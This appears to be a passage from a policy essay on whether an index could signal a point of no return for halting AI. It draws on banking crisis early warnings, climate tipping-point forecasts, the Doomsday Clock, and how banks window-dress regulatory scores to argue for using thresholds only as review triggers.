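The share of warnings followed by a crisis depends on how common crises are, and it can be well below 80%. If 20 out of every 100 periods came shortly before a crisis, the threshold would catch 16 of them but also give false alarms in about 16 of the other 80, so only half its warnings would be right. Aldasoro and colleagues also put the probability of a crisis after a warning at about 50%. If only five periods in 100 came shortly before a crisis, the threshold would give four correct warnings and about 20 false ones, so about one warning in six would be right. A point of no return for AI could happen at most once in each country, so even a good signal would probably produce mostly false alarms.

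Many of the false alarms in banking are early warnings. The credit gap often passes 9 some five to seven years before a crisis. In mid-2017 it was above the threshold in Canada, China and Hong Kong. None of them had a banking crisis in the next three years, though large Chinese property developers began to fail in 2021. *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2020) points out that the choice of threshold also reflects modelling decisions and how many false alarms people will tolerate. In Britain, any threshold above 11.5 would have missed the crisis of 2007.

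With 30 crises in their data, these economists could at least calculate how often they would have been wrong. An entrenchment index has no comparable set of past cases, so any threshold would have an unknown error rate and give a government very little basis for a decision.

Climate researchers face a problem more like AI's, because the events they want to predict, such as a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, haven't happened yet. This system of currents keeps western Europe mild. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so researchers look for this slowdown in past data and try to extrapolate the date of collapse. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimates 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. *Probability Estimates of a 21st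 Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) uses the saltiness of the South Atlantic to estimate a 59% chance of collapse before 2050, give or take 17 points.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried three such methods on artificial data from a system that could not tip. The method behind the 2057 estimate produced a tipping date every time, and the other two did so in about three quarters and about half of cases. When they applied the 2057 method to real measurements, switching to a different record of sea temperatures moved the date from the 2000s to the 3000s. Allowing for all the uncertainty in the data, they got a range from 2050 to infinity.

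They still defend looking for slower recovery, because it can show that a system has become less stable, even without dating the point of no return. An AI version could track how long firms take to recover from similar outages of an AI service. If recovery took longer each year, customers would probably be growing more dependent on the service, though the trend wouldn't show when a halt would become unaffordable.

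Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, is more sceptical. People who forecast earthquakes or market crashes can test their methods on past events, but Lohmann calls climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem, with no earlier cases to learn from, and concludes that predicting it requires a very strong theory first. Lohmann adds that a system under fast-changing conditions can tip before it reaches the threshold that applies under slow change. If politics worked similarly, a threshold taken from technologies that spread over decades could be much too high for an industry whose spending grows by 80% in a year.

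There may be no index value that marks a point of no return. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which sudden responses to small changes were rarely detectable, and suggests that adaptable systems may change gradually. Entrenchment might also increase gradually, making a halt slightly harder each quarter.

Climate researchers can draw on known physical feedbacks, models that simulate a collapse and more than a century of temperature records, yet they still disagree about whether anyone can estimate when a collapse would happen. AI entrenchment has a few plausible feedbacks, such as data centres that create the demand they were built to meet, but no theory predicts the point at which these would become irreversible.

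Since 1947, experts at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists have decided by judgement alone how close the hands of the Doomsday Clock should be to midnight, the threshold that stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) discusses AI as one of several threats, and the clock has never been closer to midnight. But the hands can also move back, as UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains. They have moved back eight times and forward 18 times, and were furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes (ITWeb).

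The Swiss business school IMD runs a similar clock, the *AI Safety Clock*, which is meant to show the risk from AI systems that operate without human oversight. IMD considers how well AI reasons, how independently it works and how much it can affect the physical world. The clock moved forward nine minutes in its first year, to 20 minutes to midnight (IMD (2025)), and another two by March 2026 (IMD (2026)). A minute on the clock doesn't stand for a fixed amount of anything, so it means nothing that the clock would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028 at its average pace so far.

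A group of experts could start a version of the Doomsday Clock for AI entrenchment immediately, because it needs no data series. It would get attention, and its reliance on opinion would be clear. But midnight on the Doomsday Clock is an event that nobody could miss, whereas the last day on which a halt was tolerable would probably look like any other day. The experts could therefore never find out whether they had set the clock correctly.

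### A trigger for review

A threshold can be useful without corresponding to anything in nature. Speed limits are useful even though nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, and the banks' cutoff of 130 works in much the same way. Governments could agree in advance to look at the evidence again if the index reaches a certain value.

Bank regulators already use the credit gap this way, consulting it alongside their own judgement when deciding how much extra capital banks should build up during a boom. Giese, Andersen and colleagues find that the gap gave advance warning of past British banking crises but caution that it may not do so in future, and suggest other indicators to use with it. Aldasoro and colleagues likewise describe a warning as the start of a closer examination.

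For AI, a government might have to publish a new estimate of what a halt would cost when the building score reaches 50, and hold hearings on preparations such as chip tracking when it reaches 80. On the rough figures calculated earlier, the score passed 50 in 2026 and would pass 80 in 2027. The use of two levels follows Aldasoro and colleagues, who add a lower threshold that catches at least 90% of crises, partly to avoid a false sense of precision.

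The trigger should also stay on for some time after spending falls. After an AI crash, customers could remain dependent for years, and the crash might be an unusually good time to consider a halt. Early warnings of banking crises have a similar problem. Property prices often weaken shortly before a crisis, so a rule that required high debt and high property prices at the same time could switch off just before it. Aldasoro and colleagues instead check whether property prices were far above trend at any point in the previous three years.

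False alarms are tolerable here because a review is cheap. Suppose a review costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of prompting preparations that would save $1 billion. The average saving is $50 million, so reviews are worthwhile even though 19 out of 20 lead to nothing. An automatic halt would need far better evidence, because a mistaken one could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

For most purposes, a yearly government review would be simpler than a trigger, and no company could influence its timing. A trigger helps mainly when the situation changes quickly, as it did when the building score tripled between 2025 and 2026, or when officials would otherwise keep putting the review off.

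Another option is to publish a range of probabilities, with the expert panel described earlier estimating the chance that a halt proposed two years from now would succeed. A fall in that range from 30–50% to 10–25% would be a strong reason to prepare sooner, even if nobody had decided which percentage marked the point of no return. Uncertainty about the date doesn't justify waiting. For someone who thinks the last date to act in time is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years, a two-year delay has a 20% chance of missing it. This fits Barnett's advice to act early instead of waiting for a signal.

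### What publication would change

An ocean current doesn't react to forecasts of its collapse, but voters, investors and companies would react to an official point of no return.

If it were announced that it was too late to halt AI, some people who want a halt would give up. Donors would move their money to other causes, and legislators would drop a bill that the experts had called hopeless. If a halt would cost 4% of GDP and those in power had been willing to pay 5%, the announcement could lower the amount they would accept to 3%, making a halt politically impossible when it hadn't been before. AI investors would also conclude that governments were unlikely to interfere. They might then lend at lower interest rates and pay for more data centres, which would raise the cost of a halt.

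A warning that the point of no return was close could help prevent it. If the warning alarmed enough people, they would be more willing to accept a halt, a halt would stay feasible, and the warning would look mistaken afterwards. If the index was far below its threshold, governments might think they had plenty of time, even as better training methods or a leaked model made a halt impossible or useless. Nobody knows how large these reactions would be, since nobody has published such a threshold for AI.

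The evidence on how companies respond is better. The Basel Committee wanted banks to lower their scores and published enough detail for them to work out how. Some apparently lowered them only for the date on which they were measured. A working paper for the committee, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, finds evidence that the scoring rules directly cause banks to shrink their positions at year-end. Pliszka and Schlam of Germany's central bank report that the designated banks cut the relevant positions about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early in the new year, according to an abstract quoted in himaginary's blog post *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか* (2025). Banks close to a threshold or facing a high capital requirement did this most.

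According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, this behaviour accounts for around half of the year-end drop, and the Basel Committee has proposed reforms. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* disputes the evidence. The forum has an interest in the answer because it represents the largest American banks, which would have to measure their positions daily under proposed US rules.

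AI companies could push an index in either direction. If a high score led to hearings and new rules, they would want a low one, and might delay contracts until just after a quarter ends or have partners sign leases for them. If people took a high score as proof that a halt was hopeless, the companies would want it as high as possible and might make payments earlier.

The design can make the score harder to manipulate. The building score counts only payments due in the next four quarters, so a company can't raise it by signing for ten years instead of five. Moving a $10 billion payment into those four quarters would add only about half a point. Hardly any company would do that unless the score were 79.8 and reaching 80 had important consequences. A published cutoff creates most of the incentive to manipulate the score, so a government that wants a trigger should use it only to start a review,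 and should average the score over several quarters.
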